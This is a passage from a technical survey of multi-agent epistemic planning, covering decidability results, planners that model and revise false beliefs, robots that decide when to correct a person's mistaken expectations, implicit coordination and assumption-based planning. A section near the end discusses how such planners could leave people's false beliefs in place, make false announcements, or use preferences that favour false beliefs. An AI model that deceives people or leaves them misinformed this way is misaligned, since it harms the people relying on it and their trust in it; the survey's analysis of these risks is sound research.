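*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) adapts this proof to another logic of knowledge. A model of the agents' knowledge represents the machine's current instruction and its two counters, storing each number as the length of a chain of worlds. In the first world of a chain, Anna cannot rule out the second. In the second, Ben cannot rule out the third, and the two agents continue to alternate along the chain. The actions lengthen and shorten the chains to match the instructions' changes to the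 counters, and the goal is for the machine to halt. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a plan exists could also solve the halting problem.

Each world added to a chain adds a level of nesting, as in "Anna considers it possible that Ben considers it possible that Anna...". A single agent who is fully aware of her own beliefs cannot produce such a chain, because she believes that she believes something exactly when she believes it. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows that with two or more agents, the problem of whether a plan exists is undecidable whatever logic their beliefs follow. With one agent, it is decidable if she always knows what she does not know, but can be undecidable otherwise.

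Limiting how deeply formulas nest beliefs is not enough to make epistemic planning decidable. The 2026 proof builds long chains whose two ends can be identified by a formula with a single level of belief. Wan, Fang and Liu (2021), in *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change*, list other undecidability results. Planning stays undecidable if actions change no facts and their preconditions nest beliefs at most two levels deep, and even if there are only two agents, one fixed action and one fixed goal. A planner therefore has to limit what its *states* can record.

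The Sally-Anne story is a good test of how planners do this. Anne has moved the marble from the basket to the box, but Sally still believes it is in the basket. Suppose the goal is for Sally to believe it is in the box, and she can look inside the box. In the standard model of belief, looking would leave her believing everything, as it did with Anna and the door.

### Storing beliefs as ordinary facts

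One way to avoid this is to turn the problem into a classical planning problem. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) represents a state as a list of statements such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" or "Anne considers it possible that Sally believes that the marble is in the box". Each statement is a series of "believes" and "considers possible" that ends in a plain fact or its negation. The designer limits how deeply these can be nested, so the number of statements is finite. A compiler turns each statement into an ordinary fact, and any classical planner that supports conditional effects can then search for a plan.

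A classical planner has no way to tell that two of these facts contradict each other. The compiler therefore adds further effects to every action:

- An action that adds a statement also removes its negation and adds everything that follows from it.
- An action that removes a statement also removes every statement that implies it.
- If it is uncertain whether an effect occurs, the action removes any belief that rules the effect out.
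- Agents who are aware of the action form matching beliefs about its effects.

When Sally looks in the box, the action adds "Sally believes that the marble is in the box". This implies that she no longer believes the marble is in the basket, so the compiled action also deletes the old belief to keep her beliefs consistent.

This method cannot represent "either-or" beliefs. For example, a state cannot record that Sally believes the marble is in one of two boxes without recording which. The number of facts also grows very quickly with the depth of nesting. Muise and colleagues measured this growth in the Corridor problem, in which agents walk along a row of rooms and announce things, truthfully or not, to everyone within earshot. The plans had eight steps.

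| Agents | Depth | Facts after compilation | Compilation time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 s | 0.03 s |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776 s | Out of memory |

Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need beliefs nested only one or two levels deep. At low depth, the planner can find long plans. In one problem, four agents search rooms for survivors, with unknown obstacles in the way, and tell each other what they find. The planner produced a 73-step plan in about nine seconds, including 0.6 seconds of search.

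Only some of these times come from problems in which agents can correct false beliefs. In the Corridor problem, hearers adopt whatever they hear. In another test problem, Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share secrets, but they accept a claim only if they have no opinion about it yet, so telling them the truth never corrects a false belief. The problem's designer chose this rule, and the compiler would accept either rule.

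### Revising a formula directly

Wan and colleagues' planner, MEPK, keeps "either-or" beliefs and does not use the compilation. It describes a state with a single formula expressing what an outside coordinator believes about the world and the agents' beliefs. A plan is a tree that branches on what the agents observe. MEPK *updates* the formula after a physical action and *revises* it after an observation or a message.

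To do this efficiently, it rewrites the formula so that each agent's beliefs become a list of possibilities. Every world the agent considers possible fits at least one item on the list, and every item fits at least one of those worlds. The items can contain similar lists for other agents. When an agent learns something that contradicts its present beliefs, MEPK revises its list as follows:

1. If some of the possibilities are compatible with the new information, keep those, add the information to them and drop the rest.
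2. If none is compatible, change each possibility to fit the information, leaving alone every fact that need not change.

Sally's list has one item, "the marble is in the basket". It contradicts what she sees, so MEPK changes it to "the marble is in the box".

The method also gives the right answers in the earlier case of the book and the magazine. Here the list has two items, "only the book is on the table" and "only the magazine is on the table". If the friend with the torch says that the book is not there, revision keeps only the second item. If the robot has removed the book, update changes each item separately, so the first now describes an empty table.

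Suppose the coordinator already knows that the marble is in the box. The plan still has a branch for the case where Sally finds the box empty, and the formula for that branch is a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, MEPK counts the branch as reaching the goal. To keep useless plans from counting as valid, MEPK requires at least one branch to reach the goal without a contradiction. However, it detects only contradictions about plain facts, so a plan may include a branch in which Anne finds that Sally believes something and then, a moment later, that Sally does not believe it.

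Wan and colleagues leave open whether revision or update is the right operation for messages. When someone tells Sally where the marble is, nothing physical changes and she revises her beliefs. But from the coordinator's point of view, Sally's beliefs have changed, which is a reason to use update.

One of their test problems, Finding-the-truth, is about correcting false beliefs. Agents start with wrong beliefs about which rooms some boxes are in, and have to discover the truth by walking around and looking. The results for two boxes and three rooms were:

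| Agents | Search method | States searched | Longest branch of the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breadth-first | 106 | 4 steps | 0.08 s |
| 1 | Heuristic | 39 | 4 steps | 0.03 s |
| 2 | Breadth-first | 1,423 | 6 steps | 7.42 s |
| 2 | Heuristic | 251 | 10 steps | 0.32 s |

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that MEPK does not scale well on these small problems. Rewriting a formula can make it exponentially longer, and the time for each revision grows exponentially with the depth of nesting.

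### True beliefs and mere beliefs

Engesser and colleagues use a simpler representation. For each fact p and each agent, they ask two yes-or-no questions. Does the agent have a *true belief* about p, meaning that it believes p if p is true and believes the opposite if p is false? And does it have a *mere belief* about p, meaning that it has an opinion but does not know? The answers give four cases:

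| True belief? | Mere belief? | The agent's attitude to p |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It observes whether p is true, and so knows |
| Yes | Yes | It has a lucky belief, which happens to be right |
| No | Yes | It has a false belief |
| No | No | It has no belief |

For the Sally-Anne task, let p be "the marble is in the basket". Sally's attitude changes as follows:

| Event | Where the marble is | True belief? | Mere belief? | Sally's attitude |
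|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are in the room | Basket | Yes | No | She observes it |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Yes | Yes | Lucky belief |
| Anne moves the marble | Box | No | Yes | False belief |
| Sally comes back and looks in the box | Box | Yes | No | She observes it |

When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief stays the same but becomes false, so the planner only has to switch the first answer from "yes" to "no". When Sally looks, the planner sets the answers to "yes" and "no", whatever they were before. This corrects her belief without ordering worlds or searching for the closest alternative.

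The method rests on four assumptions:

- All knowledge comes from observation, and an agent who observes a fact also notices every change in it.
- An agent who does not observe a fact keeps its present belief about it, or its lack of one, until it makes a new observation.
- Every action changes either the physical world or what agents observe, but not both.
- Beliefs are nested at most two levels deep.

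The planner can run the same queries on another agent's attitude. Suppose Sally leaves but then peeks through the window, unnoticed, and sees Anne move the marble. Anne's opinion that Sally has a mere belief was right only until Sally peeked. Anne expects the move to make Sally's belief false, so she falsely believes that Sally falsely believes the marble is in the basket. If Anne then notices Sally at the window, this shared observation corrects Anne's mistake.

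Two agents and one fact give 13 yes-or-no questions: one about the fact, four about the agents' attitudes to it, and eight about their attitudes to each other's attitudes. Engesser and colleagues prove that every combination of answers is logically possible, so their planner doesn't need the extra effects that Muise and colleagues use to keep states consistent. It can translate a problem into classical planning with a modest increase in size, and deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. Engesser and colleagues report no running times.

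This simplicity limits what the method can represent. Agents cannot hold "either-or" beliefs, forget anything or grow less confident over time. They acquire beliefs only by observing, so nobody can lie to them. The method also cannot represent someone who sees that Sally has her back to the basket but has no idea what she believes. To observe that Sally is not observing the marble, an agent must know the answers to both questions about her, so the agent also knows whether her belief is lucky, false or absent.

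### Believing the last value seen

*Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2023) describes a planner whose states contain no beliefs. The designer writes a function that determines what each agent can see in each state, and the planner keeps the history of states. When a goal or precondition includes a belief, the planner computes it from this history by assuming that an agent believes a variable still has the value it had when the agent last saw it. Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so she believes it is there. Once she looks in the box and sees the marble, she believes it is in the box.

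Nested beliefs are harder to compute, because one agent may see that another is looking without seeing what the other sees. To work out what agent b believes agent a believes about a coin, the planner finds the last moment when b saw a looking at the coin and takes the value b saw then. If b did not see the coin at that moment, the planner takes the last value b had seen before it or, if there is none, the first value b saw afterwards.

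Hu and his co-authors give an example in which a coin in a box shows heads, and two agents, a and b, can always see who is peeking. First a peeks and stops. Then b peeks, and the coin flips to tails while b is still looking. Now a believes the coin shows heads and b believes it shows tails. To work out what b believes about a's belief, the planner needs a value for the coin at the time a peeked. Agent b had not yet seen the coin then, so the planner uses the first value b saw later, which was heads. Agent b therefore believes, correctly, that a believes the coin shows heads.

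If the coin had flipped between the two peeks, b would have seen only tails and would wrongly believe that a believes tails. Hu and colleagues accept that no rule of this kind can be right in every case.

In this account, an agent's beliefs always come from what it has seen, so a problem cannot simply start with a false belief, the way Finding-the-truth does. The designer has to supply events that produce the belief. "Seeing" can include hearing, which allows for lies. However, the method can handle things that are hard to express as a list of facts, such as cameras that turn on the spot and see whatever lies within a certain angle.

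The time needed to work out a nested belief grows only in proportion to its depth. Hu and colleagues compared their planner with that of Muise and colleagues on problems with false beliefs:

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Goals | Muise and colleagues' planner | Hu and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1,349 s | 0.5 s |
| Corridor | 7 | 5 | 2 | No result | 0.8 s |
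| Grapevine | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 s | 2,053 s |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4 | 329 s | No result in 100 minutes |

The Corridor problem with five agents at depth five exceeded the memory available in Muise and colleagues' own test. The Grapevine results are poor because Hu and colleagues used a plain breadth-first search. In the four-agent problem it generated 134,492 states, while the classical planner generated 88. Every act of sharing a secret also has a belief as its precondition, so the planner has to go through the history repeatedly. A better search would help, but it could not treat two states as duplicates just because their facts are the same. For example, after agent a has peeked and stopped, the box and the agents are as they were at the start, but agent a now has a belief about the coin.

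### What else changes when a belief is corrected

All four planners can accept "have Sally look in the box" as a valid plan. They can also represent that Anne still thinks Sally is mistaken if Anne was away when Sally looked. In MEPK, the designer has to write every change in nested beliefs into the action. The other three planners derive these changes from information about who is aware of what.

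They have more trouble with beliefs that depended on the false one. Suppose Anne's key was under the marble, Sally believes the two are always together, and Anne has moved both. When Sally sees the marble in the box, she should conclude that the key is there too.

Muise and colleagues' planner keeps "Sally believes that the key is in the basket" because it deletes only what contradicts the new statement. Engesser and colleagues' planner keeps this belief because Sally has not observed the key, and Hu and colleagues' planner keeps it because she last saw the key in the basket. MEPK changes as few facts as it can, so it moves the marble in Sally's list of possibilities and leaves the key where it was.

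A plausibility ordering can represent her conclusion. Among the worlds where the marble is in the box, Sally would rank the one with the key beside it as the most plausible. Showing her the marble is then a valid plan for making her believe that the key is in the box. In the four planners, this plan is not valid by default. In MEPK, the designer can declare as a constraint that the key and the marble are always together, but such a constraint is permanent and common knowledge, so no agent can be wrong about it or give it up. In both MEPK and Muise and colleagues' planner, the designer can instead make the conclusion an explicit effect of looking. In the other two, Sally has to see the key itself.

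| Planner | Maximum depth of nesting | "Either-or" beliefs? | Can agents be misled by a false report? | How a false belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muise and colleagues | Set by the designer | No | Yes | New information deletes whatever contradicts it |
| Wan and colleagues | No general limit, but costly | Yes | Yes | The agent's possibilities change as little as necessary |
| Engesser and colleagues | Two | No | No | Observing a fact makes the belief true |
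| Hu and colleagues | No general limit | No | Yes | The latest value seen replaces the old one |

None of these planners stores what an agent would believe if its present beliefs turned out to be wrong, so the designer does not have to rank the possible worlds for every agent. However, a single fixed rule then corrects everyone's beliefs, even though two people who see the same marble in the same box may reasonably draw different conclusions about the key.

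### Faster search and a common input language

Planners that search directly through models of possible worlds can represent more than most of these four, but they have been slow. Muise and colleagues compared their planner with one of these, EFP 2.0, on a Grapevine problem with four agents, four goals and a nesting depth of one. Their planner took 0.47 seconds, while EFP 2.0 took 2,698 seconds, or 100 after facts irrelevant to the goal were removed. EFP 2.0 can handle "either-or" beliefs, and deeper nesting hardly slows it down. It allows false announcements only if they do not contradict what the hearers already believe, so it avoids belief revision.

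Better heuristics can reduce the number of models such a planner has to examine. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* trains a graph neural network, which takes points and the links between them as input, to estimate how far a model of possible worlds is from the goal. The resulting planner explores fewer states than an uninformed search, works on kinds of problems not in its training data, and is competitive with existing heuristics. But a heuristic only affects the order in which a planner examines states. If an action leaves an agent with contradictory beliefs, a good heuristic may lead the planner sooner to a state where every goal about that agent's beliefs seems to hold.

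Planners that rely on classical planning also become faster as classical planners improve. Muise and colleagues replaced an older classical planner with a newer one without having to change how their method handles beliefs, and the search time for one Grapevine problem fell from 216 seconds to 2.4.

These systems are hard to compare for speed because each has its own input language and its own version of the test problems. Muise and colleagues describe the smallest Grapevine problem in fewer than 100 lines. Their translation into MEPK's language has more than 12,000 lines because it has to spell out inferences that their compiler makes automatically. MEPK ran out of memory on this translation within seconds, though they call the comparison unfair. On Wan and colleagues' own version of Grapevine, with four agents and a depth of two, MEPK took 0.03 seconds and Muise and colleagues' planner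 took 0.53. Descriptions of what the planners can do also differ. Hu and colleagues write that MEPK cannot handle false beliefs, although Finding-the-truth begins with them.

A common language would make such comparisons fairer. *E-PDDL* (2021) proposes a standard way to define epistemic planning problems, based on PDDL, the usual input language for classical planners. (Wan and colleagues use the name EPDDL for a separate language.) For results to be comparable when beliefs can be false, a common language also has to specify how each agent responds to information that contradicts its beliefs. Otherwise, two planners could be given the same line, "Anne tells Sally that the marble is in the box", and model the same agents as hearing it, but accept different plans as valid because one lets Sally change her mind and the other, like Grapevine, does not.

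## Deciding when to correct another agent's expectations

A planner that can work out what the people around it falsely believe still has to decide which of those beliefs to correct. Bolander and Grosinger imagine a household robot that knows its owner, Hanna, has two false beliefs. She thinks the dispenser on the table contains sugar, but it contains salt, and she thinks the car parked behind her house is red, but it is blue. The robot should tell her about the salt if she is about to sweeten her coffee, but she may find the remark annoying if she isn't having any. She may never need to hear about the car.

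### What Hanna expects

Hanna plans to pour from the dispenser into her cup and take a sip. She considers the world with sugar more plausible than the world with salt, but she can't tell them apart until she tastes the coffee. Bolander and Grosinger use K and B for what she will know and believe after the sip, and the expectation operator E for what she expects beforehand to be true then. Eφ holds if φ is true in the most plausible of all the worlds she compares in advance.

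Hanna expects to be delighted, but after the sip she will know that the coffee is disgusting. The robot needs E to detect this *false expectation*. If it only checked whether Hanna will have a false belief after the sip, it would find none, because by then she will have tasted the salt.

"Pour, then sip" is valid as a strong plausibility plan for a pleasant drink, but it will fail. If the robot tells Hanna about the salt and she trusts it, her ranking of the two worlds reverses and the plan becomes only a weak one.

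### Which announcements are relevant

The designer gives the robot a formula U that describes the states Hanna wants to avoid, such as "Hanna is disgusted or has burned her tongue". For a given sequence of future actions, a statement φ is a *relevant announcement* if it meets three conditions:

- The present state is not undesirable: ¬U.
- The actions will lead to an undesirable state, but Hanna expects a desirable one: [actions](U ∧ E¬U).
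- If the robot announces φ before the actions, Hanna will expect any undesirable state they lead to: [announce φ; actions](U → EU).

"The dispenser contains salt" meets all three conditions. "The car is blue" fails the last, because the colour of the car does not affect how Hanna expects her coffee to taste. If she drinks her coffee black, no announcement about the dispenser is relevant, because her actions will not lead to an undesirable state.

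The robot only provides information. Hanna can then look for sugar, drink the coffee black or go ahead anyway.

### Choosing the moment

An announcement can be relevant at one moment and useless at another:

| When the robot speaks | A relevant announcement | What Hanna can still avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Before she pours | "The dispenser contains salt" | Spoiling the coffee and drinking it |
| After she pours, before she sips | "The coffee isn't sweet" | Drinking it |
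| After she sips | None | Nothing |

If the designer also wants to save the coffee, U must include "the coffee is salty", so that the robot has to speak before she pours. "The coffee isn't sweet" would not help, because before she pours it is true whatever the dispenser contains.

The robot can also speak too early, because it may not yet know what Hanna will do. In another of Bolander and Grosinger's examples, she will either go hiking or stay at home. Her backpack has a hole she doesn't know about, and her raincoat falls out unnoticed. Telling her about the hole is relevant only if she goes hiking. Once she picks up the backpack, the robot knows she will go, and she can still easily mend the hole and repack the coat. If the robot waits until she is on the mountain, the announcement is still relevant, but she has to go home for the coat. By the time she reaches for the coat in the rain,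 it is too late to tell her.

The robot should also consider what Hanna is doing. If she is on the phone, news about the dispenser can wait until she hangs up, but a reminder to take her insulin may justify interrupting her. The definition doesn't account for this trade-off between urgency and intrusion.

### Finding a relevant announcement

Bolander and Grosinger prove that when U concerns only plain facts, a program can decide whether a relevant announcement exists, and construct one, in time polynomial in the size of U and of the updated model. The procedure has four steps:

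1. Apply the actions to the model and mark the undesirable worlds in the result.
2. Find the starting worlds from which Hanna would expect a desirable outcome.
3. Construct an announcement that excludes each of those worlds.
4. Check that this announcement meets the three conditions.

In the coffee example, step 2 finds the world with sugar, so the announcement amounts to "It isn't sugar".

A running time polynomial in the size of the updated model can still be long, because the model may grow exponentially with the number of actions. For example, twenty coin tosses turn one world into more than a million.

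The announcement may also be clumsy, because step 3 describes every excluded world in full. If the model includes the colour of the car, the robot would say, "It is not the case that there is sugar and the car is red, and it is not the case that there is sugar and the car is blue." Finding the shortest equivalent statement is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

The procedure also needs the sequence of future actions as input. Bolander and Grosinger suggest that a robot could learn people's routines or infer their goals, but they have not yet implemented the framework on a robot.

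*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person believes each object to be and picks out the objects that are too far from there. A language model then selects the ones relevant to the person's current activity. This takes much less modelling because the robot does not need to predict exact actions, but the method does not check whether the person's mistake would do any harm.

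An agent can have a false expectation because it is wrong about the effects of an action, even when it is right about the present facts. If Hanna stays at home, she will read on her tablet until the battery runs out, but she does not expect it to run out. The robot has no relevant announcement to make, because the tablet is charged now and Hanna is wrong about how reading will affect the battery. Bolander and Grosinger leave announcements about the effects of actions to future work.

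### Adapting to a false belief or correcting it

In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) consider teammates who disagree about which plans will work. A robot and a human are preparing a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the human brews coffee or takes juice from the fridge. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the human thinks any combination will work.

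The robot can adapt by letting the human choose a drink and then fetching the right container. It can also explain the rule, or announce that they are having coffee. If the human has already chosen a drink and the robot doesn't know which, it can wait or ask.

Zhang and Williams's program, EPike, chooses by simulating how the task might continue over the next three physical actions. It predicts each teammate's choices from that teammate's own beliefs, then uses the robot's beliefs to predict the results. A simulation scores 1 if the task succeeds or is still possible at the end, and 0 if it fails. Because talking takes time and attention, EPike multiplies the score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement of intent.

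We can apply these rules to the drinks by hand, ignoring the possibility that the robot speaks up after fetching the mug:

| The robot's first move | Score if the human can go first | Score if the robot has to go first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch the mug without a word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explain the rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce "coffee" | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The robot should therefore adapt if the human can choose first, and otherwise explain the rule. EPike also scores any action 0 if it would surprise a teammate into revising a belief, so the robot explains such an action before taking it. The human's plausibility ordering determines whether an explanation changes her mind, and she may not trust the robot.

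Zhang and Williams compared EPike with a version of the earlier program Pike that assumes everyone shares its beliefs. Each test used two simulated agents running the same program. The hand-written tasks involved making breakfast, solving word puzzles, and search and rescue, and they ran each program 20 times on every task. In the randomly generated tasks, the agents disagreed about zero to three constraints. They generated ten tasks for each combination of settings and ran each program twice on each task.

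On the random tasks, EPike succeeded more often than Pike when it had enough time to search, and its failure rate was always lower. When EPike did not succeed, it had usually run out of time before finding a good action, so the task stalled. Pike was more likely to take a wrong action. EPike's running time rose steeply with the number of constraints on which the agents disagreed.

These results show that modelling a teammate's beliefs helps when the teammate reasons as the model predicts. They don't show how well EPike would work with people, who may choose differently or find the explanations tiresome. The tests also assumed that both agents see every action.

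### Plans that others can continue

EPike's simulations build on *implicit coordination*, in which agents share a goal but do not agree on a plan beforehand. Each agent plans so that the others can see, from their own points of view, how to continue. In Bolander's example of the father and the birthday present, the father telephones the employee at the second post office and says only that he wants to get the present. The employee can see that it is there and realises that he needs to know this, so she tells him. He can then plan the rest himself.

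*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) defines the idea with a similar case. Bob is borrowing Anne's apartment while she is away, and she has left the key under the doormat. Anne knows that the plan "Bob takes the key from under the mat" would work, but she can't rely on it. Bob doesn't know where the key is, so she has to tell him first.

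Write ((a))φ for "action a is possible and leads to φ". A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is an implicitly coordinated plan for the goal γ if

K₁((a₁)) K₂((a₂)) … Kₙ((aₙ)) γ,

where Kᵢ stands for the knowledge of whoever performs action aᵢ. Each agent must know, when its turn comes, that its action is possible and that the rest of the plan will work. For Anne's plan, the formula is K_Anne((tell Bob)) K_Bob((take the key)) "Bob has the key".

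The other agents don't need to know the plan in advance. Suppose Anne has a letter for Carol but can only hand it to Bob, who can pass it on. Bob doesn't know at first whether the letter is for him or for Carol, but Anne knows he will read the name on the envelope, so handing him the letter is a good first step.

This definition uses knowledge, so Bob can be ignorant but not mistaken. Zhang and Williams keep the perspective shifts but use plausibility models, so teammates can have false beliefs and revise them.

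### When valid plans fail together

Implicit coordination guarantees success if all agents follow the same plan. If several plans would work, the agents may choose different ones. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) shows that they can then fail even though each plan is valid. In its example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five squares, and the goal is to get it to either end. One agent can only move it left and the other only right, one square at a time. Both agents know all this, and each has two strong plans: the first agent moves the piece all the way left, or the second moves it all the way right.

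| Type of agent | How it chooses a plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | It leaves the work to the other agent if it can | Both wait forever |
| Naively eager | It does the work itself if it can | The piece can go back and forth forever |
| Optimally eager | It picks a shortest plan, and does the work itself if there is a tie | The piece reaches one end |

Optimally eager agents succeed because the first move breaks the tie. Once the piece has moved left, the left end is one step away and the right end is three, so the second agent leaves the piece alone. Bolander and colleagues prove that such agents always succeed if they have the same information throughout and their plans cover whatever the others might do.

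Even these agents can fail when they have different information. Suppose the first agent knows only that the left end is a target, and the second knows only that the right end is. Each moves the piece toward the target it knows, so the piece goes back and forth forever. No rule for choosing plans prevents such failures in every case. Bolander and colleagues show that for any group of two or more agents, there is a solvable problem on which the group can fail.

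Communication can help. In another example, two robots in a narrow corridor each know their own destination but not the other's. If each robot visibly powers down at its destination, the other learns that its partner has arrived. Both robots can then arrive in seven moves, compared with five if they had known both destinations from the start.

The agents with the chess piece could also learn from each other's moves. If the second agent assumes that the first is acting sensibly, a move to the left suggests a target on that side. The agents in the 2018 paper do not draw such conclusions, and Bolander and colleagues leave this reasoning to future work.

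### Leaving a false belief in place

A planner that can predict the effects of a false belief can also exploit it. EPike already does so in a mild way. When the human can choose first, the robot scores highest by letting her keep thinking that juice can go in the mug, because correcting her carries a penalty of 0.1. The drink comes out right, but she may make the same mistake with a teammate who doesn't adapt. EPike's score leaves out that later mistake because it covers only the present task.

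Zhang and Williams don't let their agents lie about their beliefs, but the agents can still stay silent. Bolander and Grosinger's definition doesn't require a relevant announcement to be true. If Hanna thought the dispenser might also contain chilli powder, falsely telling her that it did would deter her as well as the truth would. Bolander and Grosinger's procedure would still produce the true statement "It isn't sugar", but a designer who uses another method should add the condition that the robot knows its announcement is true.

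Bolander and Grosinger concentrate on physical danger and discomfort, but they note that a state can also be undesirable because of what someone knows. For example, Hanna may want to keep a secret from Ben, and the robot could warn her when he is about to find out.

Keeping someone ignorant can be a legitimate goal. Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on a puzzle in which Alice and Bob hold three cards each from a pack of seven, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Bob must publicly tell each other their hands without revealing to Eve who holds any of their cards. In about two hours, the planner found a solution that consists of two true announcements. Alice, who holds cards 0, 1 and 2, announces that her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245. Bob holds at least one card from each of the other four hands, so he knows which is hers, but Eve can rule out only two of the five. Bob then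 announces Eve's card, which tells Alice his hand.

A more general danger, Klassen and colleagues point out, is that a planner given only a goal may treat every plan that reaches it as equally good, apart from the cost of the actions. A robot told to tidy the kitchen may rearrange the cupboards and leave people not knowing where anything is. They propose adding preferences about what people believe at the end of the plan. These preferences can favour true beliefs, but the method works equally well for false ones.

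One experiment used a version of Grapevine in which four agents can make false announcements. Without any preferences, the planner found a 4-step plan. With 32 preferences for true beliefs, of which at most 16 can hold at once, it found an 11-step plan that satisfied 15. With 32 preferences for false beliefs and the same limit, it found a 7-step plan that satisfied 11. A designer who wants a robot to leave people with accurate beliefs therefore has to include that goal among the robot's preferences and decide how many extra steps it is worth.

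## Planning on assumptions, and checking and repairing the plan during execution

Hanna's robot protects her plan by finding the false belief that would make it fail. An agent can protect its own plans the same way if it knows which beliefs each plan depends on.

Suppose a commuter wants to get home from her office. She can walk the whole way or take the subway from a nearby station. She doesn't know whether the subway is running and can't find out before she leaves. Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith use this example in *Assumption-Based Planning* to show what is wrong with *conformant* planning, which looks for strong plans that need no observations. The only conformant plan is to walk home, but most people would assume that the subway is running and take it.

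### Adding assumptions to a plan

An assumption-based plan is a pair (ρ, α). Here α is a sequence of actions, and ρ states what the planner assumes at each point along the way, using only facts that the designer allows it to assume. The pair is valid if it meets two conditions:

- In every possible course of events that fits the assumptions, the agent can carry out all of α and reaches the goal.
- At least one possible course of events fits the assumptions.

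Without the second condition, contradictory assumptions would make any plan valid, as Anna's contradictory beliefs did.

Often the planner needs assumptions only about the initial state. If h is such an assumption, (h, α) is valid exactly when α is a conformant plan for an agent that knows h in addition to everything it already knew.

The definition does not require the agent to believe its assumptions. If the commuter does believe that the subway is running, her plan works in all her most plausible worlds. But like Andersen's default planning, this method ignores the other worlds even if she would not notice that she was in one of them.

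Davis-Mendelow and colleagues find assumption-based plans by translating the problem into a classical one. They extend Héctor Palacios and Hector Geffner's translation, which describes what the agent knows. For each fact L, the translation includes a fact KL, meaning "L is known", and, for each relevant case t of the unknown initial state, a fact KL/t, meaning "L is known if t was true at the start". After the subway ride, for example, the planner knows that the commuter is at the far station *if* the subway was running.

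The extension adds Assume(t) actions, which turn each KL/t into KL. Assuming that the subway is running therefore makes her arrival known. If an assumption contradicts something already known, the action deletes a fact called *ok*, which the goal and all ordinary actions require. A classical planner can solve the translated problem, and the Assume actions in its solution are the plan's assumptions.

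A planner that could assume anything might assume that the commuter is already at home, so by default the program A0 never assumes facts that appear in the goal. It can also rank assumptions by giving each Assume action a cost. On a rainy day, "the road is dry enough to cycle" should have a higher cost than "the subway is running".

Assumption costs can be added together, unlike ranks in a plausibility ordering, so a planner can use them to recognize that a plan with ten assumptions is riskier than a plan with one. If the assumptions are independent and each one's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose assumptions are most likely to all be true.

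Davis-Mendelow and colleagues compared A0 with a simpler translation, in which the planner picks one complete initial state and so assumes an answer to every open question. These are some of the results, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| Problem | A0 | Simpler translation |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries by truck | 0.2 s, 2 assumptions | 0.4 s, 92 assumptions |
| Storing crates | 1.8 s, 4 assumptions | 125 s, 4 assumptions |
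| Storing more crates | 3.4 s, 3 assumptions | No plan in time |
| Three locks and keys | 37 s, 3 assumptions | 0.04 s, 13 assumptions |
| Collecting many coins | Failed: too many facts | 68 s, 25 assumptions |

A0 usually makes fewer assumptions, but its translation can become very large. In one of the smaller coin problems, A0 found a plan of length 8 with five assumptions when an assumption cost twice as much as an ordinary action, and a plan of length 31 with no assumptions when an assumption cost ten times as much.

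Deciding whether a plan exists can become easier as the planner is allowed to assume more. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, as in conformant planning, if the planner may assume none of the uncertain facts, and PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning, if it may assume all of them.

### When the descriptions of actions are incomplete

The commuter's uncertainty is about the state of the world. A planner may also have an incomplete description of what its actions do. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, assume that the initial state is known and that the descriptions are correct as far as they go. They then look for four kinds of risk in a plan:

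- An action might undo something that a later action needs.
- An action might have an unlisted precondition that is false.
- A listed precondition will be false when the agent reaches the action.
- The plan relies on an effect that the description doesn't list.

Only the first two kinds of risk can arise in a plan that would work if the descriptions were complete. The program finds these risks in one pass from the last action to the first, keeping track of the facts that later actions still need. A designer can remove a risk by declaring, for example, that an action's list of preconditions is complete. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan without risks cannot fail under their assumptions.

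Counting risks can help even when the designer declares nothing. Suppose someone has to post a letter and collect a coat from the cleaner's, which requires a receipt. If she posts the letter first, she might lose the receipt on the way. Collecting the coat first avoids that risk.

Garland and Lesh tested the method on randomly generated problems in which some preconditions and effects were hidden from the planner:

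| What the planner had to choose | Success rate of all plans | Success rate of the half with the fewest risks | Success rate of the tenth with the fewest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of seven actions | 76.7% | 83.1% | 87.6% |
| One of two actions at each of ten steps | 74.7% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

Their method evaluates finished plans and treats each risk separately. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, a planner that searches for robust plans from the start and accounts for risks that matter only in combination. The designer lists the *possible* preconditions and effects of each action. An *interpretation* specifies which of these are real, and DeFault estimates the number of interpretations in which a plan would fail.

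In their example, a plan has three actions and five open questions, which gives 2⁵ = 32 interpretations. The plan fails if A ∨ B ∨ (C ∧ D) is true, where

- A means that the first action needs something that is missing,
- B means that the first action destroys something the second needs,
- C means that the second action destroys a certain fact, and
- D means that the third action needs that fact.

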